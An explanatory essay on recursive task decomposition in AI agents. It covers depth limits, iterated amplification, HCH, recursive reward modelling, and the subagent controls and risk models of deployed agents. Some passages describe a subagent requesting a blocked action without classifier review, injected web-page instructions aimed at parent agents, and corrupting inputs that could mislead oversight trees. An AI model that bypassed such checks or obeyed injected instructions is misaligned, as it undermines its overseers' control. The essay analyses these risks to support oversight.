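# The capability cost of limiting recursive task decomposition for safety

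## Task trees, recursion depth and depth limits

Recursive task decomposition is a way for an AI system to handle work that is too large to do well in one go. The system splits a task into subtasks and gives each one to a new copy of itself, which can split its subtask again. Each copy is an agent, a model that works in steps and can use tools such as a file reader or a command line. A depth limit bars agents a certain number of layers down from creating more agents. Developers set such limits to keep runs bounded and predictable. The capability lost is whatever the system could have done with more layers.

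### A security audit as a task tree

Suppose a company asks an AI system to find the security flaws in 4.2 million tokens of code (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested models on codebases of up to that length. One of those models, GPT-5, had a context window (the amount of text a model can attend to at once) of 272,000 tokens, so this code would fill it more than fifteen times. Even inside the window, answers get worse as the prompt gets longer, an effect researchers call context rot.

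The agent that receives the company's request is the root. It uses the folder names to pick out three parts: login, payments and file uploads. For each part it writes a task message, such as "look in these folders for ways to make a payment without permission, and report each with its file and line". The scaffold then starts a new agent on each message. A scaffold is the ordinary program around a model that passes it prompts, runs its tools and starts other agents. Each new agent, called a subagent, has its own context and reports back to the agent that started it.

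In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts with its own standing instructions, the task message, the project's general rules and a snapshot of the code repository. It does not get the parent's conversation or the files the parent has already read. If the company told the root that it will soon retire the upload service, the uploads agent gets this information only if the root includes it in the task message. The subagent may then read fifty files, run tests and drop several false leads, but it returns only a summary to the parent.

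Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, reduce recursion to two operations. A call pauses the parent and opens a new context that holds only the subtask. A return deletes that context and adds only the answer to the parent's text. In this basic version, the child has no access to the root task, and the parent does not keep the wording of the subtask it delegated. Yang and colleagues define a variant to fix each gap, and they used both fixes when they trained a model on logic puzzles.

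Once the root has all three summaries, it combines them, merging duplicates and ranking the flaws by severity. It may also find that a weak check in the login code makes a harmless-looking payment function dangerous. Only the root can make this connection, because in the design that *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes, agents with the same parent share no memory and cannot message each other. It can do so only if one summary includes the weak check and another includes the payment function.

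Subagents can divide their tasks just as the root agent does. The payments agent may split its task into card handling, refunds and invoices if it is too large. The refunds agent may find three suspicious functions and start a verifier for each. In the system from *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts a subagent with an ordinary function call in a Python program. The parent can run its children all at once, or one after another when a later subtask needs an earlier result. The root task, its subtasks, their subtasks and so on form the task tree, with one agent or model call at each node.

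Separate contexts also reduce how much agents have to read. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure a run by adding up, over all steps, the earlier material the agent has to carry along. If every step adds one unit, an agent working for 300 steps carries 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 units in total. Three agents working for 100 steps each together carry 3 × 4,950 = 14,850, plus whatever one of them needs from another. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting the work never raises the total if a single dependency joins the two sides. The proof assumes that someone knows the whole course of the work in advance, and it ignores methods such as compressing old text. In the audit, nobody knows the dependencies beforehand, so the root has to guess where to split the work.

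For coding agents, *Spine* (2026) distinguishes between splitting a task and delegating it. The refunds agent could examine its three suspicious functions one by one in its own context, without starting any subagents. A depth limit leaves that option open but removes the fresh contexts that subagents would provide.

### How many agents a tree holds

Recursion depth is the number of layers below the root, which is itself at depth 0. The branching factor, b, is the number of subtasks into which one node splits its task. A full tree of depth d has one root, b children, b² grandchildren and so on down to b^d agents in the lowest layer. The total is N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. Multiplying by b and subtracting the original sum cancels everything except the two ends, so (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1, and therefore

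N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

For the audit, with b = 3 and the code divided evenly:

| Depth d | Agents in the lowest layer | Agents in the whole tree | Tokens of code per lowest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1,400,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 467,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | 156,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 121 | 52,000 |

Each additional layer roughly triples the number of agents, and about two thirds of all agents are in the bottom layer. With this branching factor, depth 3 is the shallowest depth at which an agent's share of the code fits into a 272,000-token context window.

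A tree can be made wider instead of deeper, up to a point. If the root had 81 children, each would get the same 52,000 tokens at depth 1, and the tree would need 82 agents instead of 121. But the root would have to read 81 reports instead of three, which at 2,000 tokens a report is 162,000 tokens instead of 6,000. The middle layers of a tree exist largely to merge reports, and they can lose information each time they do.

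In real trees, branches differ in depth. One branch stops early because the upload code is short, while another reaches the limit. The formula then gives an upper bound on the number of agents, with b as the largest number of children that any agent has. The formula does not work when b = 1. In that case, each agent hands its work to one other, so the tree is a chain of d + 1 agents.

### Two meanings of "depth 1"

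On the count above, a depth limit of d allows d layers of subagents. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the settings of the coding agent Codex, uses the same count. The root session is at depth 0, and a maximum depth of 1 allows direct children but nothing below them. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* also defines depth as the number of subagent levels below the main conversation. Gandhi and colleagues specify that their depth of 2 means three levels including the root. All depths from here on follow this count, even where the source numbers them differently.

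Conversion matters because the same term can describe different systems. In their formal definitions, Yang and colleagues count the root, so D = 1 is a model that makes no recursive calls, which is depth 0 here. Their introduction, however, uses "depth 1" for shallow recursion, where the model does call itself, so the two uses differ by one level.

The same depth limit can also allow different capabilities, depending on what runs at each node. For Zhang and colleagues, too, depth 0 means no sub-calls and depth 1 means one layer of them. But at their depth 1 the children are plain model calls, and only a higher limit allows children that can write programs and make calls of their own. A Codex subagent at depth 1 is a full agent with tools. In the audit, a plain model call could judge the payment function that the root pasted into its prompt, while a full agent could open the files that use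 the function and run a test. Comparisons between sources therefore have to consider what runs at each node as well as the depth.

Loops and tool calls do not add depth, so an agent that reads 500 files in succession is still one node. The depth of a problem is also distinct from the depth of the agents working on it, because a chain of ten dependent steps may fit into one agent's context.

### What each kind of limit stops

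Scaffolds usually enforce a depth limit by denying agents the tools to delegate. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, Codex disables its delegation tools at the maximum depth. Claude Code withholds its tool for starting agents in most cases, and a subagent at the limit does the work itself. With a limit of 2, the audit would lose its verifiers, and the refunds agent would have to check its three suspicious functions in the same context where it flagged them.

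A depth limit rules out endless chains more cleanly than any other failure. *LCM* (2026) describes an agent passing its entire task to a copy with an identical prompt, which passes it on again, so that no agent ever does any work. A depth limit ends this after d handovers. *LCM* instead requires each handover to strictly reduce what the agent is responsible for, so the chain must end even without a fixed number of layers. The tree can still grow large under this rule, because agents could divide the audit down to single lines of code.

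A depth limit does not restrict breadth. With a limit of 1, the root can still start one agent per file. An experimental Codex feature works much like this, starting one worker for each row of a table, and OpenAI recommends it for audits with one file, package or service per row. A parent that can write code can also start thousands of subtasks with a short loop, without writing out each one. A cap on children per agent prevents this, but without a depth limit, a tree capped at three children per agent can still grow deeper indefinitely.

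Such caps often limit only how many agents run at once. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the manual for an agent program, describes a cap on each agent's active children, so an agent at its cap can start a new child once one finishes. By default, Claude Code does not start another subagent while 20 are running, but it sets no maximum per session. The audit could still run all 121 agents, a few at a time.

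A cap on the total number of agents limits the size of the tree, but not its shape. With a cap of 13, the agents could form the full tree of depth 2, a root with 12 children, or a chain of 12 handovers. The login branch might also use all the remaining agents before the payments branch has begun. Yuan and colleagues applied both kinds of limit in their main experiments. Subagents could not create further subagents, and a run could use at most four agents.

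Step limits apply within a single node. They stop the uploads agent from running the same failing test all night but have no effect on how many agents exist. Gandhi and colleagues set a step limit for each agent as well as a depth limit. In Claude Code, an agent that runs out of steps returns its work marked as partial, which at least warns the parent. In LangGraph, a software library for building agents, the confusingly named "recursion_limit" setting caps the number of steps, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains. It does not limit layers of subagents.

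A spending limit caps the total cost of a run, whatever the shape of its task tree. Claude Code has one for runs without a user present, and LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short* quotes its description as "Maximum dollar amount to spend on API calls before stopping". LinuxJedi then asks what the program that launched the run gets back when the money runs out. The answer could matter in the audit, where the budget might run out after 20 of the 27 lowest agents have reported but before the root has combined anything. The company would then have paid for an audit without a result.

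### What stopping early might cost

Some proposals for supervising very capable AI rely on deep trees. In amplification, an overseer answers a hard question by consulting many copies of a model on easier subquestions, and those copies may do the same. Products use much shallower trees, and Claude Code stops by default after three layers. How much capability a system loses by stopping there depends on the task, the model and the checks. A search for passwords left in the code divides neatly by folder, but a search for a flaw that runs through login, payments and refunds does not. The model has to judge when to split a task and write instructions that an agent with no other context could follow. The checks are any tests of a subtask's result before the parent uses it, such as running a test suite or having a second model review it. If an agent at depth 3 wrongly reports "no flaws found", that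 result passes through two more summaries before it reaches the root, and the agent at each layer between may catch the error or make it harder to notice. A depth limit shortens that path, but it can also remove the agents that would have done the checking, as it removed the three verifiers from the audit.

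## How amplification reaches a deep tree

At depth 4 the audit has 121 agents, and a company can afford to run them all. The trees in some oversight proposals have more nodes than anyone could run. Iterated amplification avoids running the whole tree by training a model to give directly the answers that a small tree would give, then using that model as a helper in the next small tree. Each run is only one layer deep, and the depth comes from repeating the training.

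### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that no single person can do or judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can supply correct answers to train a model on such a task, but a person may still be able to split it and combine the partial answers. The audited code, at 4.2 million tokens, is too long for any expert to read in full, but an expert could still ask whether anyone can make a payment without permission and decide what a "yes" would mean for the company.

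One round involves a human overseer, H, and the current model, X:

1. H receives a question and works out a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H uses these answers to answer the original question.
4. Training adjusts X so that it gives H's final answer straight away, without subquestions.

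Steps 1 to 3 are amplification, and step 4 is distillation. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human answering a question with access to a model M, and describes the training as getting M to imitate Amp(M). Human time is expensive, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model that learns to split questions and combine answers the way H does, and this model produces X's training examples.

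At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that don't require X's help. X learns to copy these answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle. X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, improves in a similar way, but the rules of the game determine who has won. In iterated amplification, the only standard is H's judgement in choosing subquestions and weighing the answers.

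### From training rounds to layers

Suppose the first model, X₀, imitates an unaided person perfectly. It is equivalent to a tree of depth 0, with one node. In the first round, H consults two copies of X₀, which makes a tree of depth 1 with three nodes. Distillation trains X₁ to give the same answers in a single call. In the next round, H consults two copies of X₁. Each copy answers as well as three people in a tree would, so H now has the equivalent of seven people at depth 2, although the run itself contained only H and two model calls. After k rounds, the number of nodes is

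N(k) = 1 + 2 × N(k − 1), with N(0) = 1, and therefore N(k) = 2^(k+1) − 1.

This is the formula for a full tree with a branching factor of 2 and a depth equal to the number of rounds. After 99 rounds, N is 2^100 − 1, or about 10^30. Running that tree directly at a billion calls per second would take about 40 trillion years. If each round instead trains on ten million questions, with three calls for each, all 99 rounds need about three billion calls. At the same speed, those calls take about three seconds, plus the time for training.

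The comparison assumes perfect distillation, which no training method achieves. Ten million examples cover a tiny share of all possible questions, and X has to generalise to the rest. Allowing a factor of 100 for this gives 9,900 rounds, but that factor is an optimistic guess. A model of fixed size also cannot do the work of 10^30 people in one call unless it finds shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues think it may find some, because training discards the tree and leaves X free to treat a problem as a whole. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes Christiano's aim as an agent about as capable as one that some known learning algorithm would produce without safety measures, which is more modest than the size of the tree suggests.

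Each round of amplification adds a layer to the tree only if H can consult several copies of X. If H could ask just one copy a single question, 99 rounds would produce only a chain of 100 people.

A depth limit in a scaffold does not restrict the number of training rounds, so an agent that may not start any subagents could still have been trained through 99 rounds. In principle, a developer could use training to make up for some of the depth that the limit removes at run time, but only for the kinds of question that the training covered.

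### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. They used small models based on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and replaced the human with a hand-written program.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Shuffle half as many times, then do the same again | 7,000 |
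| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition and ask for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this point's group? | Find a point on the way to a labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
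| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, the program splits a question about 32 shuffles into two questions about 16, asked in order because the second starts from the first one's answer. It splits those into questions about 8 shuffles, then 4, then 2. The program can answer questions about 2 or 3 shuffles without X, by looking up where a single shuffle sends an item. The full tree has depth 4 and 31 nodes, but nobody ever ran it. Instead, X learned to answer questions about 2 and 3 shuffles first, then 4 to 7, and so on up to 32 to 63. The program used what X had learned about each range to answer questions about the next.

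Each layer lost some accuracy in two places. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate than X had been one layer down, because it needed several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. The losses stayed small enough for X to learn all five tasks, almost as fast as models trained on the true answers. Those models needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the splitting program but used about twice as much computation per question.

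In the rule for shortest paths, the program finds the first step from one point to another by passing X the same question it was given. It then compares X's guess with an alternative, such as a random neighbour, and keeps the better one. In an ordinary task tree, this would be the endless handover that *LCM* forbids, but it works across training rounds because X's guess gets a little better each time.

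These early results came from favorable conditions. The trees were shallow, every split was correct, and the program could look up any basic fact it needed. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments give no evidence about whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments do show that repeated one-layer training can build several layers of capability when the splits are right.

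### HCH

Christiano defined an ideal version, HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), to ask where such training would lead if nothing went wrong. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, explains it with a person named Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

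HCH has no depth limit. A branch ends when someone finds a question easy enough to answer alone. The depth can be unlimited because HCH is a theoretical target that nobody intends to build. Iterated amplification would approach it if distillation were perfect and the rounds never ended. Researchers can ask separately whether HCH would give good answers and whether training gets close to it.

In this basic form, now often called weak HCH, people can only ask and answer questions, so different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Strong HCH lets the people in the tree message each other and use a shared memory. Zhu reports that Christiano came to use "HCH" to mean strong HCH. Shared memory matters most for tasks that build on accumulated knowledge, such as designing a rocket when nobody in the tree has learned calculus.

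A finite version might give each person one day and ten subquestions and stop at depth 9, which makes ten levels including the root. The tree would hold about 1.1 billion people and use three million years of working time. One proponent guessed that this could be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if people could also point one another to material without copying it out, but added that most people are less optimistic. A sceptic pointed out that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

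Zhu defends the optimistic view with a chain of estimates. If someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and each drop of 20 IQ points makes a person 100 times slower, then someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The argument depends on how much extra time is needed to make up for lower intelligence. If there are ideas that a person cannot reach in any amount of time, adding more people does not help. Christiano treats this as the central uncertainty in *Towards formalizing universality*, because amplification seems to scale only if large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

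### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies recursion to judging work. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates what an agent does, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to score well on the reward model. This fails when the user cannot tell good work from bad. In recursive reward modelling, the user first trains an agent A₁ on a task simple enough for the user to judge alone. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on.

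One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating whole novels is slow, so a second agent helps the user by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracking how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the helper in the same way.

A₁ learns from the user's unaided judgement, so k − 1 layers of helpers support the judging of A_k. Leike and colleagues set no maximum for k. They argue by analogy with logic that it has to grow with the difficulty of the task. An unaided user can handle problems of the form "there is an answer x that passes the check". With one helper, the form becomes "there is an answer x that passes the check for every y the helper brings up". Each further agent adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Mathematicians can write practically every formal statement they care about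 with a finite number of alternations, and Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover very general tasks. By the same analogy, a cap on k would exclude tasks that need more alternations than the cap allows.

Two conditions must hold at every level. The helper's task must be easier than that of the agent under review, which is plausible wherever judging is easier than doing. The user must also split the judging so that no aspect is left out. If nobody checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, training may change the ending in any way. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the split while another looks for missing aspects. The researchers leave open whether small mistakes by A_{k−1} cause larger ones in A_k. As k rises, the user does a smaller share of the judging and has to trust the helpers with the rest.

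### Why each person sees so little

Among 10^30 nodes, some will go wrong by chance. Christiano calls the remedy reliability amplification. Three agents each propose an answer, discuss the proposals and vote on them. If one agent in a thousand goes bad, two of the three go bad only about three times in a million, and a single bad agent should lose the vote. Computer engineers have long used the same method for calculations, where all three runs should give the same result. An open question, however, can have many good answers. If it has 99 good answers and one bad one, honest agents may all propose different answers. Unless they can recognise each other's answers as good, the bad one still wins 1% of the time.

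Voting also fails against an input that misleads everybody. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano points out that ten copies of a person shown the same corrupting argument will all go wrong. The proposed defence is for the group to split each question until no one sees a piece complicated enough to contain such an argument.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 different questions contain no such attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. People could test the assumption at the lower number. By Christiano's estimate, ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and a deliberate search for attacks would find them at least ten times as often as random sampling. Saunders equates the range of 10^8 to 10^30 inputs with about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. Saunders calls a person limited to inputs this short a low-bandwidth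 overseer, in contrast to a high-bandwidth one, who can read anything for between 15 minutes and a day. At the lower end of the range, a table listing the right response to each possible input could replace the person.

Small inputs make deep trees necessary. To cover a 100-page design document of 40,000 words, a person who can read 10,000 words needs only four helpers, each with a quarter of the text, so depth 1 is enough. If everyone is limited to ten words, a parent can read only two five-word answers, so the branching factor is 2, and the document splits into 4,000 ten-word pieces. Since 2^12 is 4,096, the tree needs depth 12 and about 8,000 people just to cover the text once. Reasoning about the design would take more layers.

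The restriction also removes abilities. Christiano borrows an example from the researcher Wei Dai, in which a bilingual person translates a sentence well by seeing all of it and using knowledge they cannot put into words. If nobody may see the whole sentence, translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and only suggest a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses if the system can learn to safely use outside help, including human translators. Saunders concludes that a model trained this way would no longer learn how to reason from humans. It would instead learn explicit rules of reasoning, which people would first have to work out.

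Simple subquestions can combine to produce something harmful. Someone might split "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?". Both sound harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for a rough and possibly wrong model of the user. Distortion can also build up as agents pass an instruction along, and Zhu considers one that has passed through 100 layers of well-meaning delegates. Christiano proposes training every agent to be cautious about whether it is really helping, and to ask its overseer when unsure. This assumes that the 100 layers distort this caution less than they distort the instruction. Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if this assumption were false.

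### Objections to HCH

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that Christiano's replies to single difficulties seem to make others worse, and that no consistent set of choices makes the whole scheme work. For example, limiting each person to short inputs protects the tree from attack but takes away human skills, and allowing longer inputs to keep those skills lets attacks in.

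Other sceptics compare HCH to an endless bureaucracy. Christiano and colleagues had used the comparison in their own favour. They argued that organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, and that copies of X have no careers to protect. The copies can also work one after another, and they need not be efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The sceptics answer that most people in large organisations mean well, and that these organisations fail less because of politics than because it is hard to divide problems cleanly. Even when a software manager explains a whole project in detail without dividing it, the team may still build the wrong thing.

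The hardest case is a question that nobody thinks to ask. Suppose the person at the root of the audit does not know that a weak login check can make a payment function dangerous. They never ask anyone to compare the two, so the audit misses the flaw even if every report is correct. They could start a subtree to work out what else to ask, but the people in it may not know about the danger either.

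Defenders of HCH reply that the root should wait before splitting a hard question. It could pass the whole question to many teams that try different approaches and criticise each other, and an unlimited tree could devote more than 99% of its effort to such checks. Sceptics answer that watching the teams does not reveal a question that all of them missed. One defender concedes that the defence is weaker for iterated amplification than for HCH, because real training cannot support such elaborate structures. Checking also uses layers that would otherwise go to harder problems, so a depth limit would weaken the defence early.

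A related objection is that a good split may exist but be hard to find. A long proof may break down into lemmas that are each easy to check, but somebody has to think of the lemmas. In debate, an oversight method in which two models dispute an answer before a judge, a strong model can supply the split, but in HCH the people must find it themselves. People usually get better at dividing up a subject as they learn it, whereas each person in HCH starts afresh and stops after an hour or a day. With 10^30 people, literal HCH could instead try enormous numbers of splits, but a trained model probably could not imitate such a search.

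Much of this dispute is about how much work is left in solving a problem once a person has correct answers to every slightly easier one. If that work stays manageable however hard the problem is, each extra layer lets the tree solve harder problems, but if it grows with the problem's difficulty, some problems will be too hard for a tree of any depth.

A newer doubt, from 2026, is that models have learned from nearly all human writing, yet AI companies mainly improve them with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not by repeatedly amplifying their reasoning. The reason could be a flaw in language models, a limit of human reasoning that would also have stopped HCH, or a limit of reasoning itself. One reply is that the last explanation is partly right, because thinking cannot replace missing evidence. More forecasters cannot predict the weather months ahead from imperfect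 measurements, and an agent that runs the payment code may learn in a minute what a large tree could only guess. Another reply is that the companies' method contains a form of amplification, since a model works on a problem for a long time and training then makes it reach the answer faster. The companies' choice is therefore weak evidence that amplification has a ceiling, and may only mean that training on checkable answers costs less.

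## Depth limits in deployed agents and the risks they address

Amplification may require dozens of layers, but today's agents stop after a few. Their developers limit depth mainly to control cost and keep runs from growing out of control. A lower limit can also reduce the risk of an agent doing serious harm, but only if it leaves fewer agents able to do harm, and other controls address that risk more directly.

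### The limits in three products

| Product | Documentation as of (2026) | Default depth limit | Can users change it? | Agents at once, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 23 November | 3 | Yes | 20 in a session |
| Codex | 17 June | 1 | Yes | 6 |
| OpenClaw | 25 October | 5 | Yes, from 1 to 5 | 5 children per agent |

According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code's subagents could not start subagents of their own until 10 June 2026, when Anthropic allowed nesting up to five layers deep. On 21 July Anthropic turned nesting off by default, which set the depth limit to 1, and on 24 July it raised the default to 3. Anthropic gave no reason for either July change in the release notes.

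Anthropic adjusted other controls in the same weeks. On 7 July it made agents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent. On 17 July it capped each session at 200 subagents, and on 21 July it added the limit of 20 running at once. It dropped the 200-agent cap on 7 August so that long sessions could keep starting agents. Nesting came back within three days of the limit on simultaneous agents. Judging only by the dates, Anthropic seems to have worried more about how many agents ran at once than about how deeply they were nested.

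Anthropic does not enforce the limit of 20 in sessions that use a setting called ultracode, and resuming a finished subagent can push the count above 20.

In June, OpenAI advised Codex users to keep the depth limit at 1 unless they needed recursive delegation. By 3 September, the depth setting had disappeared from the Codex guide, which now listed a cap on how many subagents can be open at once, with a default that Codex chooses. OpenAI may have removed the depth limit or kept one that users can no longer adjust. In the June guide, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, it could also do so when standing instructions in a project's files called for it, and ChatGPT's highest setting, Ultra, could delegate on its own initiative. OpenAI's Agents API, a service for developers who build their own agents, also has a setting for the number of subagents running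 at once.

OpenClaw limits the number of active children for each agent separately, so the total allowed multiplies with each layer. With five active children per agent and five layers, the default settings permit a tree of 3,906 agents, counting the root. In Claude Code, the whole session shares the 20 places, however deep the tree is. OpenClaw's depth limit is only slightly more permissive than Claude Code's, but its default settings allow far more agents to run at the same time.

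### The reasons developers give

In June Anthropic said the original limit of five layers was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". The 200-agent cap was similarly meant to stop runaway delegation loops. Anthropic introduced the limit of 20 so that a single message could not start an unlimited number of agents.

OpenAI explains that a broad instruction such as "delegate each part of this review" may make sense for the root agent, but if every child follows it too, each layer multiplies the number of agents. OpenAI warns that this uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer. It thinks a cap on open agents doesn't solve the problem, because deeper recursion still makes it harder to predict what a run will cost and how it will proceed.

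OpenClaw describes a lower depth setting simply as a way to get non-delegating agents sooner. It justifies the limit on children per agent as protection against "runaway fan-out" from one parent.

None of these reasons is about an agent taking a harmful action. Predictability comes closest, because a person can follow four agents more easily than four hundred. The main reason to use subagents is that context is limited, which is an argument against a strict depth limit.

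Developers mostly handle harmful actions through permissions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Five days after introducing nesting, Anthropic extended this review to the launch of subagents, because a subagent had been able to request a blocked action without review. A depth limit of 1 would not have prevented this, since it still allows one layer of subagents.

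The classifier also reviews a subagent's work and final report before the report reaches the parent. The subagent may, for example, have read a web page containing instructions aimed at the agents above it. Claude Code scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages and marks what it finds. It also labels each report as carrying no authority from the user. Anthropic cautions that the scan does not determine whether text is malicious, so the permission checks still have to catch any harmful command that results.

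Subagents in OpenAI's Codex run inside the parent agent's sandbox, which restricts what their commands can access. If an action needs new approval and no user is available to give it, the action fails and Codex returns the error to the parent.

### How depth adds up to harm

There can be a good safety case for a depth limit even if developers don't make it. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, such as deleting a customer database. The chance that none of N agents does so is 0.99^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^N. If the first agent is at depth 0 and every agent has two children until depth d, then N = 2^(d+1) − 1.

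| Depth d | Agents | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 7 | 7% |
| 3 | 15 | 14% |
| 4 | 31 | 27% |
| 5 | 63 | 47% |

On these figures, lowering the depth limit from 5 to 3 cuts the risk from 47% to 14%. The 1% risk per agent is an invented figure and would be far too high for a real product. To keep the whole tree's risk below 1%, each agent's risk would have to be below about 0.07% at depth 3 and 0.016% at depth 5.

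The whole reduction comes from having fewer agents. A root with 62 direct children has a depth of only 1 but the same 47% risk as the binary tree of depth 5. OpenClaw's default settings show how much breadth matters. In a full tree of 3,906 agents, even a 0.1% risk per agent makes at least one harmful act 98% likely. A depth limit of 3 reduces the tree to 156 agents and lowers that probability to 14%.

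However, fewer agents may not mean fewer dangerous actions. Suppose the security audit takes 630 commands, each with the same small chance of doing damage. The total risk is the same whether 63 agents run ten commands each or three agents run 210 each, so a depth limit reduces harm only if it leaves some of the work undone. The limit could even increase the risk per command, because an agent with a very full context may lose track of an instruction such as "don't touch the live database".

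Agents that share a model and instructions are also likely to fail together. In the extreme case, either all of them cause harm or none does, and the risk is 1% at every depth. The damage may be much worse, though, since at depth 5 all 63 agents go wrong at once. However correlated their failures are, the chance of any harm can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, which for the binary tree is 3% at depth 1, 15% at depth 3 and 63% at depth 5.

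The calculation also treats all agents as equally dangerous. Most agents in the audit only need to read code. If only the root can change anything, and reading is harmless, then the direct risk stays at 1% however many agents read code. The root might still act on a wrong report, but that is an error in the work and should be addressed by checking the answers.

### Delegating work and delegating the right to act

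Wang's branching model, from September 2026, distinguishes delegating work from delegating the right to act. In the audit, an agent delegates work when it asks a child agent to read the refund code. If it also gives the child a password that allows changes to the payments database, it delegates the right to act. A tree of agents can therefore delegate work through many layers while delegating the right to act through only a few.

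A branching model follows something that can be passed on again and again, like a surname or an infection. Here it is the right to act. Let m be the average number of children to which an agent holding this right passes it on. The model has three regimes:

- If m is below 1, the right to act soon stops spreading.
- If m is exactly 1, it still stops spreading eventually, but it may reach a very large number of agents first.
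- If m is above 1, it may spread forever.

A simple case shows why the regimes matter. Suppose an agent with the right to act passes it to two children with probability q and otherwise to none, so that m = 2q. Let p be the chance that a single agent does harm, and s the chance that an agent and all its descendants do none. The agent itself must do no harm, and then either it has no such children or both of their branches must be safe. Therefore

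s = (1 − p)(1 − q + q × s²),

and the risk for the whole tree is 1 − s, taking the smaller solution for s. With invented values for q and p, the results are:

| q | m | Risk if p = 1% | Risk if p = 0.1% | Risk if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 13% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Making each agent ten times safer makes the tree about ten times safer when m is 0.8, but it cuts the risk only to about a third when m is 1 and hardly helps when m is 1.2. At m = 1.2, one tree in three never stops growing, and some agent in an endless tree will eventually do harm, so the risk cannot fall below 33% however small p is.

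Any finite depth limit removes this floor, because making each agent safe enough can reduce a finite tree's risk to any level above zero. With m at 1.2 and a limit of 3, the tree has about five agents on average, so the risk is 5% if p is 1%, and 0.05% if p is 0.01%.

But a finite limit does not guarantee any particular level of risk. At a limit of 100, the risk is about 33% if p is 0.01%, and even at a limit of 3, it is 37% if p is 10%. To promise that the risk is below 1%, a developer has to know, in addition to the depth limit, how dangerous each agent is and how readily agents pass on the right to act.

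Under the model, a developer could also stay safe with less loss of capability by keeping m below 1 only for the right to act and letting agents delegate harmless work freely. For the audit, this would keep all the extra reading and checking that a deep tree allows. It requires clearly separating work from authority, which is hard in practice. An agent that can read customer records and send web requests could leak the records even if it has no permission to change anything.

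### Controlling authority

*Progressive Risk Vesting* deducts from a risk allowance when an agent receives authority. Suppose the company accepts a 2% chance of serious harm from its audit. The scaffold might deduct 0.5 percentage points each time it gives an agent write access to the payments database. Four such grants use up the allowance, so the scaffold refuses the fifth. If no deduction understates the risk, and agents can do harm only with authority that the scaffold has deducted for, the total risk stays within 2%. This holds for any shape of tree, even if the agents tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances.

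The scaffold needs to make the deduction before the agent acts. If it made the deduction only after an agent had finished, it could give write access to 20 agents in parallel while the full 2% still appeared to be available.

The hard part is estimating how much risk each grant adds. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's risk is below 0.5%, testers need about 600 runs without a harmful act. For 0.01%, they need about 30,000. The tests also have to resemble real use, and testers may not know in advance which passwords and files an agent will come across. If the estimates are guesses, the 2% figure is also a guess. Still, the developer has to state how much risk each grant adds, which nobody has to do when choosing a depth limit.

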